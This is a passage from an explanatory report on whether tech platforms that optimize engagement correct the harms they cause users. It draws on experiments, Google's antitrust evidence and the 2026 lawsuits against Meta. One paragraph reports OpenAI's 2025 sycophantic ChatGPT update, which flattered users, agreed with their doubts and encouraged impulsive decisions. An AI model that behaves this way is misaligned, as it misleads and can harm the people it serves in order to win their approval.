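| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 if they opened the app | 0 | 0 (−1.5 if they opened it) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, the session almost doubles in length and the person loses nine-tenths of the benefit. They still come back, because a session is slightly better than not opening the app. At p = 0.92 a session would leave them worse off, so they quit. An analyst who tracked only the number of items viewed would see it climb steadily and then drop to zero.

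The longest session, of 20 items, comes at a p of about 0.909, just before the person quits, and its net value is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest session always has zero net value when the platform varies only moreishness. Retention therefore falls only after the person has lost all the benefit the app once gave them.

A company does get an earlier warning if its users differ. Someone with better things to do, say with a W of 1.2, would gain 6.8 from a session at a p of 0.5. At a p of 0.9, that person would lose 2.8 and leave, while the first person would stay. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest watching for longer sessions combined with fewer users.

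Moreishness can make a person better off. Suppose the items that people find hard to resist are also more enjoyable, so that v equals 2 + p. Net value then rises from 10 to a peak of 14.7 at a p of 0.68, in a session of about 12 items. Removing everything moreish would therefore make this person worse off. But maximizing viewing would still extend the session to about 29 items, where its net value is again zero.

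Long sessions can also be a bad sign when impulse plays no part. Suppose someone can learn all they need from two repair videos worth 3 each. With W at 1, the videos' net value is 4. A padded series of ten videos worth 1.3 each has a net value of 3, but it keeps the person on the platform five times as long.

The same viewing figures can therefore mean that people are better or worse off, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to find out which. It could insert reminders to take a break, which give people who are watching on impulse a chance to leave, while those who still want to watch will carry on. If many people leave right after a reminder, the content is probably moreish. The platform could also ask people how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they do.

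The model assumes that people decide deliberately whether to open the app and correctly predict how the session will go. It leaves out habit, which may keep people using the app long after it has stopped benefiting them. The model can show only that such losses are possible, and experiments are needed to measure how large they are.

### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) tried to measure unwanted use directly with an experiment. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

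Some of the participants could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. The economists did not pay them to use this feature, but 89% used it. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. People who already used these apps exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for a limit.

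A tool like this belongs in the third row of the table of value and return, at least if return means time spent. A company that judged it by time spent would see a loss similar to the one Facebook and Instagram saw when they moved people to chronological feeds. The tool's effect on daily active users might be much smaller, since someone with a 30-minute limit can still open an app every day. The experiment's reported results don't include that effect.

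The economists also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others, so about a fifth of the reduction lasted. This is direct evidence that using social media now raises demand for it later. It doesn't show that the added demand is harmful, because, as Allcott and colleagues point out, a habit can also come from learning or investment that benefits the user.

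The economists combined these results with a model of habit and temptation, and estimated that people with perfect self-control would reduce their use by 31%, or 48 minutes a day, on average. The reduction would be less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

That figure is less certain than the effect of the limits, which was about half as large. Both come from people who had volunteered for such a study, and the economists had helped them choose limits that matched their stated goals. Without that help, fewer people would probably have used the feature. But reweighting the sample to resemble American adults increased the estimated excess, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020.

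Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 48 minutes of excess use a day costs each person only $4.62 over three weeks, or about 27 cents per excess hour. A cost this small makes sense if most of those hours are only slightly worse than what people would have done instead. The researchers also stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it.

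Two of these economists, working with two others, had earlier paid people to leave Facebook altogether for four weeks (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). They recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked each how much money they would want to deactivate their account. About 61% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen part of this group $102 to deactivate and compared them with the rest of the group.

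Leaving Facebook freed up an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media. They knew less about the news. Their well-being, measured by an index of survey answers, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, about 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as individual therapy. About 80% said the break had been good for them.

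People who were paid to take a break from Facebook still used the app 22% less several weeks after the experiment. If they had been using Facebook exactly as much as was good for them, the break would have given them little reason to use it less afterwards. The researchers suggest either that Facebook is habit-forming or that people enjoyed life without it more than they had expected. In both cases, Facebook's figures for active users before the break had counted visits that people later chose to give up.

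But people resumed most of their visits to Facebook and still put a high price on it. Before the break, the median participant wanted $100 to stay away for four weeks. The break reduced the amount people wanted for the following four weeks by at most 14%. So the surveys suggest that people were slightly better off without Facebook, but the payments they wanted suggest that giving it up would be a large loss. The researchers don't think it is clear which measure should take priority, because survey answers about well-being leave out some of what people care about, and other studies show that small changes in how the question is asked can shift the amounts people name.

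### Using an app because everyone else does

People may also demand a high price for leaving a platform because they would be leaving alone. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) measured the value of using a platform separately from the value of its existence. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram in an experiment that used real money to encourage honest answers.

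The researchers first asked users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked the same question, but supposing that other participating students at the university would also receive an offer to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or want to be paid, to have all the participating students deactivate, including themselves.

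| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Wanted for leaving when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would prefer everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first row is the usual kind of evidence that people value social media. The last two suggest that many people use TikTok or Instagram but would prefer that nobody around them did. Users who wanted the platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, which 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users gave as their main reason.

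Here is how this can happen, using made-up numbers. Suppose Maya values a month at $100 if Instagram doesn't exist, $80 if she and her friends all use it, and $50 if only her friends use it. She uses Instagram because $80 is more than $50. She would want at least $30 to quit by herself, but would pay up to $20 for everyone to quit.

Now suppose Instagram adds a feature that makes it more obvious who is absent, and the value Maya places on a month of being left out falls to $30. She gets nothing from the feature, but she would now want $50 to leave. She is less likely to quit, so retention improves. In their 2023 draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to make things worse for people who don't use their products. They give the example of the green message bubbles that show iPhone owners when they are texting someone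 with a different phone.

An ordinary holdout couldn't reveal such a trap, because the friends of the people in it carry on as usual.

The sums in the experiment are meaningful only if students took the idea of a campus-wide deactivation seriously. The researchers promised to carry it out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants thought there was about a 45% chance of that for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platforms' existence even less. The researchers also asked about map apps to check whether people simply dislike technology companies, and only 5% wanted a world without map apps.

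The finding that a substantial share of users would rather everyone left is much firmer than any estimate of how large that share is. In the money questions, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on it, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it when the researchers asked directly. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure than the money questions, at 57%. College students may also feel more pressure than most adults to be where their friends are.

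### What people say they want, and what they choose

The problem may be smaller for individual posts than for whole apps. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

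People rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement and stated preferences were aligned on average. But they rated the political tweets that Twitter picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological timeline. Twitter's ranking also favored angry tweets and ones hostile to the reader's political opponents. Reading the ranked tweets made people angrier, but also a little happier.

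Since ranking also makes people spend more time on Twitter, Milli and colleagues conclude that it matches how people behave better than what they say they want, particularly in politics. Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is different from scrolling past them. Still, the results support a fairly mild complaint about engagement ranking. It picked tweets that people wanted slightly more than the newest ones, but it did worse on politics, which many people find unpleasant.

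One can object that stated preferences are aspirational. People may say in a survey that they want fewer arguments and more science because they would like to be that sort of person, and then feel bored when they get it. In Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues' *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), 58 Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them tried changes to the site for two weeks. Some had to type why they had opened Facebook, and then saw reminders of their answer. Others used the site without a newsfeed. Both changes helped students stay on task, but those who got reminders often found them annoying, and some of those without a newsfeed worried about missing something.

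The time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues are harder to dismiss in this way. People were willing to pay for them, and the reduction in use lasted for 12 weeks. This is also behavior, and it conflicts with what the same people do without a limit.

People's choices also depend on how a company presents them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021 about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% did. When Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. Neither number is clearly the share of people who actually want to hide likes. Companies that treat behavior as the true measure of preference have often influenced that behavior by choosing the default.

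Following stated preferences can also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they wanted most. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People's stated preferences are a better guide to what they value than their clicks, but people may still want to hear mostly from their own side.

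### Why the measured effects on well-being are small

If ranking for engagement seriously harmed people, the harm might show up in their well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. On a ten-point life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point.

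In 2018 Facebook tested a ranking change intended to promote "meaningful social interaction" by surveying 100,000 people. It found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and those from whom it was withheld for six months. An Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. These results are strong evidence against the idea that a particular ranking formula makes the average adult miserable within months.

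They are weaker evidence that ranking does no harm. Giving up Facebook completely for four weeks raised well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. In a later study, about five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05. If removing the entire product has an effect that small, changing the order of posts would usually have a smaller one, even if the order caused much of the harm.

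Detecting small effects also takes many survey answers. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 answers in each group. For an effect of 0.02, it needs about 39,000. Surveys about satisfaction with the platform itself have the same problem. Two companies at Cunningham's workshop used such surveys to judge changes, and participants agreed that most ranking changes didn't affect the answers enough to measure reliably. Surveys therefore can't easily replace counts of return visits.

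An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a change lowers well-being by half a standard deviation for 5% of users and leaves everyone else unaffected, the average falls by only 0.025 standard deviations. Diet videos, for example, may be fine for most people and bad for someone with an eating disorder. A company would have to look for such a group deliberately, because the people in it may be among the most frequent visitors.

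## When acting on long-run evidence pays the company

A company that discovers a lasting harm to its users usually has to give up income to fix it, so the self-correction claim holds only if the fix is also profitable. That depends mostly on how much of the users' loss becomes lost revenue for the company, and on the period over which the company adds up the costs.

### Weighing a quick gain against a slow loss

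The following rule is only an illustration. Suppose a change earns a company a constant g dollars a year from the first day but also harms users, who would eventually value that harm at V dollars a year. Because some users leave, visit less often or stop looking at ads, the company's own loss grows toward a share s of that amount, or sV dollars a year. The loss follows the same kind of curve as Google's ads blindness, with time constant T.

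If the company discounts future income at a rate r, the gain is worth g/r today and the loss is worth sV/(r(1 + rT)). The company loses by the change only if

sV > g(1 + rT)

A company that can see the whole eventual loss doesn't need to be unusually patient to act on it. With a discount rate of 10% a year and a time constant of three months, rT is 0.025, so the loss has to exceed the gain by only 2.5% to be worth avoiding. Even with a rate of 20% and a time constant of a year, the threshold is only 20%.

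The share of users' losses that reaches the company's accounts, s, makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a change earns the company $1 million a year and costs users $4 million. The company should drop the change if s is at least 26%. If s is only 10%, the company has a financial reason to drop it only when users lose more than $10 million a year.

The value of s varies widely between harms. It is high when users learn to ignore ads on a site that sells clicks, and low when ads annoy people who keep using Facebook anyway. It can even be negative, as when a feature makes people more afraid of missing out and they open the app more. The company then gains from the harm, and no value of V is large enough to make the company stop causing it.

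The rule also assumes that the company counts the loss for as long as it lasts, but most teams count for a much shorter time. The next table shows how large the eventual loss must be, relative to the gain, before a team that adds up both over a fixed period sees a net loss. The time constant is again three months.

| Period the team counts | Eventual loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
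| Two weeks | 13.7 |
| One quarter | 2.7 |
| Six months | 1.8 |
| One year | 1.3 |
| All future years, discounted at 10% | 1.025 |

When a company undoes a harmful change, it loses the extra income on the first day, but users' trust or habits take months to recover. If they recover as slowly as they declined, a manager who judges by the next quarter's results will think the reversal was a mistake unless the revenue it eventually restores is at least 2.7 times the income the company gave up.

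### What worse results would cost Google

Users who have a good alternative can leave when a product gets worse, so competition should raise s. The antitrust case *United States v. Google* produced some rare evidence about a company with little competition. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His opinion cites an internal 2020 Google study of the effects of worse search results. Mehta concluded from it that Google would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. He treated the freedom to change a product without worrying that users will leave as a sign of monopoly power.

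Pandu Nayak, who led Google's work on ranking, had explained the study under oath in October 2023 (The Capitol Forum, 2023). Google scores its results from 0 to 100 for "information satisfaction." About 16,000 raters follow a 160-page guide to judge whether the results for a sample of searches match the query and come from reliable sources. Nayak said that removing all of Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. The study estimated how a one-point drop, about twice that loss, would affect people's use of search.

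Google kept the size of the effect out of the public hearing. Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who says he set up the experiments, later hinted at it in posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. He agreed that the judge seemed to have concluded that "1% is basically zero."

Google's employees draw the opposite conclusion from the same study. Nayak said the company ran it to test the belief, until then "almost an article of faith," that better results make people search more. Nobody tells users when the ranking changes, but he said they "subliminally notice that search got better" and use it more. Moulton insisted that the effects are big. He found it "Kafka-esque" that lawyers would use experiments Google runs because it wants to improve search to argue that it has no incentive to improve it.

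Both sides can be right about a number like 1%. Google earned about $104 billion from search in 2020, so a 1% loss would be about $1 billion a year, easily enough to justify paying engineers to keep the results good. But under the decision rule, Google would weigh that loss against what it could gain by letting quality slip. If a one-point drop in quality eventually costs 1% of revenue, any change that causes such a drop but raises revenue by clearly more than 1% would be profitable. Worse results can raise revenue by far more than that, as when the bug that ruined Bing's results raised revenue per user by 30%.

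A loss of about 1% for two Wikipedias' worth of quality suggests that s was low, though nobody has put a money value on what users would lose. The study may also understate the true effect. Moulton pointed out that it compares two very noisy measures. If half the variation in the measured quality changes were random error, a standard regression would find only half the real effect, so a measured loss of 1% would mean a true loss of 2%. Nayak said the analysts had warned that use fell in a straight line only over the range they tested. If Google made its results much worse, it might lose far more traffic than that line predicts.

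A company may still pursue quality when it faces little competition. Nayak testified that when Google improves the quality of the pages it shows, its live test results tend to get slightly worse, partly because people click less once it demotes clickbait. A company that cared only about short-run clicks would drop those improvements. Google instead treats the raters' scores as its most important measure, and it did so even when, according to Mehta, it had little to fear from rivals.

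Google is appealing the ruling. Lee-Anne Mulholland, its vice president for regulatory affairs, argues in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026) that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to." The government filed its reply in October 2026, when the appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing (U.S. Department of Justice, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*, 2026).

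The market has also changed since the study. Mehta wrote in his September 2025 remedies decision that generative AI might transform competition in search, and that tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots for information they used to get from search engines, as PPC Land reported. If people would now switch more readily, the 2020 figure is too low for today.

### A fight over counting searches

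In early 2019, Google's managers argued about a target that could have rewarded worse results. One of the company's goals for the year was to increase commercial queries (searches by people who may want to buy something) by 2%. The leaders of the search team discussed this target in emails that the government later used as evidence (Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019), in *Getting ridiculous*).

Shashi Thakur, a senior search engineer, compared Google to a shopping mall. Each store is a task the user wants to get done, each product a shopper looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. If shoppers find things quickly, they look at fewer products per visit but come back more often. Thakur wrote that the team could not steer the number of queries precisely unless it stopped working to make searches more efficient.

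The finance staff also wanted to add three or four million people to a goal of 1.85 billion daily users, an increase of about 0.2%. Thakur replied that he had no way to change the number of daily users so precisely. Trying to meet the higher goal anyway would mean what he called hacking engagement.

Nick Fox, the head of product for search, explained the conflict by comparing Google to a factory whose revenue is price times quantity. The ads team was responsible for the price of each widget, and the search team for how many the factory made. The ads team felt that the search team was doing too little to increase the quantity. Fox preferred the search team's approach. He wrote that the ads team's approach produces "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries," along with strong revenue growth.

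A few years after Google halved the ads on its mobile search pages, Fox, one of its own executives, was complaining about screens full of them. The complaint suggests that the pressure to add ads came back. It doesn't show that Google had undone the cut, because Fox was probably describing particular searches rather than the average.

On February 5 the ads team declared a "code yellow," Google's term for an internal emergency. Revenue was likely to end the quarter well below plan, partly because searches were growing more slowly than forecast. The next morning Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote to Fox that "we are getting too close to the money."

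The rest of the dispute came out when Gomes testified in October 2023 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). The code yellow ended after seven weeks, when the ads team had met its goals. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited "heroic" work on revenue per thousand (apparently per thousand searches). But search volume was still weak, and he told Gomes that the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side."

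Gomes drafted an angry reply. Google could easily increase queries in the short term "in user-negative ways," he wrote, and "the easy ways are almost all bad." His example in court was turning off spelling correction, which would make people who mistype a word search again. He also thought that using query counts to decide which changes to launch would have "a subtly bad effect" even if everyone agreed to avoid the bad methods. A team that tests many harmless-looking changes and keeps those that raise queries will sometimes keep one that raised them by making people search again.

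Gomes told the court that he would never have considered such changes, had written the draft in a moment of annoyance, and didn't believe he had sent it. He objected to the metric because a better product should help people find answers quickly, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

The search and ads teams eventually agreed on another measure, the number of *semantic user needs*, which groups related queries together. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries but has one need. Looking for a restaurant afterward would count as a second need. Turning off spelling correction would raise the number of queries without raising the number of needs. This measure is close to Bing's solution of counting sessions instead of queries.

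The pressure for more searches continued after the code yellow. In May 2019 Jerry Dischler of the ads team wrote that its short-term objective was to reverse a sudden loss of revenue caused by fewer queries, and that "we're neutral to mechanism" (Dischler (2019)). Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of search in 2020.

Government lawyers chose these emails to make Google look bad, and Gomes was defending the company when he explained them. None of the emails shows Google making search worse to get more queries, but they do show that a company with excellent long-run data can still turn to a short-run target during a bad quarter. In this case, a senior manager's objections helped change the target, and he raised them before any experiment had shown that users were leaving.

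### Giving up time spent at Facebook

Facebook went further in January 2018, when it began to favor posts likely to start conversations between friends and family, which it called "meaningful social interactions." Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The benefits Facebook could measure were small. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 holdout test the change raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%, for example from 200 in every 1,000 people to 201. Other measures, such as whether the feed showed posts from people who mattered to the user, changed by amounts that were barely significant or not significant, even in large samples.

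Facebook may have expected to gain from accepting less time spent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen leaked, that comments and original posts had been declining in 2017 and that employees feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. If Facebook was acting on that fear, it gave up some time spent in the short run to protect retention, as the self-correction claim predicts.

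The same reporting described a harmful side effect. The new ranking gave a lot of weight to comments and reshares, and people also comment on and share posts that make them angry. Publishers and political parties noticed what spread and posted more of it. Facebook's staff proposed fixes, but according to an employee's account of a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg would not launch a broader version of one if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure Facebook had introduced as an alternative to time spent.

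Facebook kept the weight on comments and shares for political posts until 2021, three years after the original change. It may have seen little reason in its retention figures to act sooner. If angry political arguments bring people back, as Cunningham's account of partisan posts suggests, even the results of a perfect long-run experiment would have been a reason to keep them.

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed a change much faster, though not because of long-run evidence. The share of people who returned to its chatbot, ChatGPT, each day or week had become an important measure at the company, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A new version of the underlying model did well in A/B tests, so OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, although some of its expert testers had thought it "felt" slightly off. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered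 people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. After public complaints OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28, far too soon to see any effect on retention. It also promised to block future launches over such behavior even when A/B tests look good. Complaints can also bring a model back. When OpenAI later replaced that model family with GPT-5, users who had grown attached to the old one protested until OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, as Futurism's *What Obsession?* reported.

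### Quarterly targets

A company that wants to keep its users for decades can still reward its teams for harming those users if it judges the teams on one quarter's results or a two-week test. Basing team targets on a one-year holdout brings the multiple in the earlier table down to 1.3, so a company gets most of the benefit of a long view by measuring results for a year and gains little more by measuring them for ten.

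This works only if the team that causes a loss also sees it in its own results. In Fox's factory, extra ads raise the price of each widget, and the ads team gets credit for the increase. If the ads also make people search less, the quantity falls, but that drop appears in the search team's results. Suppose a new ad format brings in $10 million a year but eventually costs $15 million through lost searches. Google loses $5 million overall, but the ads team's results show a $10 million gain, while the search team's show a $15 million loss that it did not cause.

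Google guarded against this in two ways. Fox wrote that the ads team generally tried to raise revenue while keeping the user experience neutral. Google also kept revenue figures away from the people who ranked the ordinary results, so they could not tune the results to earn more. Moulton said the separation was so strict that he never learned how his experiments on search quality affected ad revenue.

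But with this separation, the people who measure quality can't see revenue, so they can't tell whether better results pay for themselves, and someone higher up has to weigh quality against revenue. The separation also came under strain during the code yellow, when the ads team wanted help meeting its plan. Gomes was willing for his team to investigate lost queries "but not to help with revenue loss." Fox wondered whether such requests were "our new reality."

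Fox also suggested that the search team could keep its query target but leave out projects that lowered queries by making searches more efficient. Thakur objected that those projects affect the same product and the same users as the projects that raise queries. Under Fox's rule, a team could meet its target while total queries fell. The rule would avoid punishing people for improving search, but it would still reward only the work that made people search more.

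### Rival services

Competition gives a company a reason to fix problems that its own tests miss. In 2017 Google's search staff found that Bing was faster than Google on the searches they compared. In late 2018 Vint Cerf, a Google employee who helped invent the internet's basic protocols, told Gomes that Bing had immediately found something Google could not. Gomes answered that Google was ahead in its systematic comparisons, but that its push for fresher results might have made them somewhat less relevant. Cerf also thought Bing's image search was better, and Gomes told him to expect a lot of improvement in Google's.

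Gomes said in court that Google had been working on all these things anyway and got its ideas from imagining an ideal search engine rather than from watching competitors. This is hard to disprove, because a company that keeps improving its product can always say the work had started earlier.

Google's plans for Europe are better evidence. In 2019 the company was preparing for a screen that would ask people with new Android phones in the European Union to choose a search engine. A presentation called "Go Big in Europe" covered the revenue at risk. Staff were to estimate each year's expected loss and the revenue Google might gain by investing in its product. Gomes testified that nobody knew what would happen. But the plan fits the idea that keeping users satisfied is worth more to the company when switching becomes easier.

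Strong competition can also make a company respond much faster than a long experiment would. In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" because Google was catching up. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI paused some of its other projects for eight weeks to focus on improving ChatGPT.

But competition pushes a company toward whatever makes people switch, which may not be good for those people. Suppose two video apps each get 50 minutes of a person's evening. If one adds a feature that makes it harder to stop watching, it gets 60 minutes and the other drops to 42. If both add it, each gets 55, and the person loses 10 minutes of sleep. Each app gains by adding the feature, whether or not the other does. Once both have it, an app that removes it alone loses 13 minutes, but if both removed it, each would lose only 5.

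Competition therefore gives a company more reason to correct a harm when users notice it and dislike it enough to leave. When the harm keeps people watching, s is negative, and a rival makes it more expensive for either company to stop. Stopping then pays only if something other than users' choices, such as an advertisers' boycott or a legal penalty, makes continuing more expensive.

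## Young users: what the 2026 court cases show

A legal penalty can make a feature too expensive to keep even if people still use it. In 2026, American juries began deciding whether Meta and YouTube had harmed young people, and Meta ended the largest case by accepting limits on how long teenagers can use its apps. The trials also revealed some of what Meta knew about its young users, so they partly test whether a company corrects a harm it has studied.

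### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman named Kaley. Her case was that a social media addiction dating from childhood had made her mental health problems worse. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Section 230, a 1996 law, shields companies from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they argued lead to longer and less intentional use.

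On June 9 the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

Unless the appeals succeed, the verdict settles what these two companies owe one person. It doesn't show how their products affect the average user. Suppose that 10 of every 100 teenagers would become depressed anyway, and that a feature raises the number to 11. The average effect is small, and 10 of the 11 depressed teenagers would have been depressed without the feature. But the feature harmed the eleventh, and a jury has to decide from one person's history whether she is that teenager. So the small average effects in studies of well-being don't show that the jury was wrong about Kaley.

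Several other cases settled before a jury reached a verdict. In May, Snap, YouTube, TikTok and finally Meta settled a lawsuit, due for trial in June, over the costs to public schools (Claims Journal (2026)). In late October, Meta settled with an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi during jury selection (MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026)). Snap settled with her and a 16-year-old girl on November 2. They had blamed its app for depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

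A settlement is weak evidence about the facts. A company may settle to keep a strong claim from reaching a jury, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if the claim is weak.

### What Meta knew about its young users

The documents and testimony are the most useful evidence. In Los Angeles, these included Zuckerberg's 2016 target for time spent, which covered users in general, and Mosseri's acknowledgment of problematic use.

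In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that its internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than it acknowledged publicly (NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026)). He also said that Meta focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this was bad for them. He told the court that if people step away from the product, "they [Meta] are not going to make any money" (AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

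Béjar is a critic of the company, and his account of its motives is opinion. The evidence about particular features is easier to assess. Instagram had built several tools that could protect teenagers but left people to turn them on or respond to them.

Meta offered a setting that hides like counts. When it was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% kept it on. With the setting off by default, Meta could truthfully say it offered the option while more than 99% of users saw no change. The published figures don't separate teenagers from adults, and the two groups may respond differently to defaults.

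Instagram's own study found that hiding likes helped only a little on average, so whether Instagram hides them by default may matter less. Some teenagers may have benefited much more, though.

A second tool, "Take a Break," prompted teenagers to close the app. NPR reported that lawyers for the states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting it when very few teenagers used it. Such a tool reduces engagement very little because so few people use it.

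The clearest case of a rejected change is Quiet Mode. According to the former data scientist who testified in 2026, Instagram's leaders did not approve it as a default for younger teenagers. He said such defaults would have reduced engagement, but the loss might have been temporary, as it was in Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications.

Instagram knew about the problem but did not change the default. The change it rejected might eventually have made up for the loss if the loss was temporary. But if the loss would have been permanent, Instagram's retention figures gave it no reason to protect teenagers from interruptions.

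### The companies' defense

Meta denied the states' allegations. It argued in part that it could not have misled consumers about whether its services were addictive, because social media addiction is not a recognized psychiatric condition (The Next Web's *Meta will pay up to $16.68bn*).

That is a reasonable answer to a charge of deception but a weak answer to the charge of harm. A teenager can lose sleep to an app without having a diagnosis, and studies of self-control have measured unwanted use among adults without relying on diagnoses. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) raises the broader objection that experts reject the science behind the verdicts, and that lawyers have relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects to get around Section 230.

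Meta also pointed to the separate Instagram accounts it had added for teenagers, which have stronger privacy and messaging protections and restrictions on content. Child safety experts and some former employees told AP that such features are little more than window dressing. Both sides could support their view with data on how many teenagers keep each protection on and what happens to those who do. A randomized test of a protective default would provide better evidence, and Meta routinely runs randomized experiments.

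The documents warrant some caution because opposing lawyers chose which ones the court would see. At the Oakland trial, the lawyers showed a slide about Meta's response to government regulation that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The witness said he didn't remember writing it, according to the Daily Journal. One slide doesn't show how a company of Meta's size usually makes decisions. The evidence on like counts and Quiet Mode is more informative because it concerns specific choices and what the company expected from them.

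The trial might have tested more of this, but it ended in its second week, before Zuckerberg testified. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had found that the two sides genuinely disagreed about important facts, including whether Meta had deceived the public and designed its products harmfully (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). Meta then settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury resolved those disputes.

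### From optional tools to defaults

On August 26, Meta announced the settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Gonzalez Rogers approved it within hours. Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026) reports a maximum of $16.68 billion, based on court papers. AP gave $17 billion, and NBC News gave "up to $16 billion" in the headline of *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction suit with states* (2026), probably by rounding down the same maximum.

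AP's figure is close to the states' total of $17.1 billion, which consists of at least $12.1 billion over ten years and $5 billion that depends on what other platforms do (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). Meta gave a total of $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate deal with Texas. The gap of about $0.4 billion between the court papers and the states' total is not explained in these accounts.

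The restrictions matter more here than the money. The table compares some of them with what Meta had offered before, using the terms listed by the California Attorney General (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026) and the Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026).

| Concern | What Meta had done | New rule for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Offered a setting that few people turned on | Meta can't show them |
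| Long sessions | Offered "Take a Break," which few teenagers used, according to the states | Pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes, and a limit of two hours a day across both apps |
| Notifications | Offered Quiet Mode, but at one point didn't approve it as a default for younger teenagers | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days |
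| Use at night | Not reported | Both apps blocked by default from midnight to 6 a.m. |

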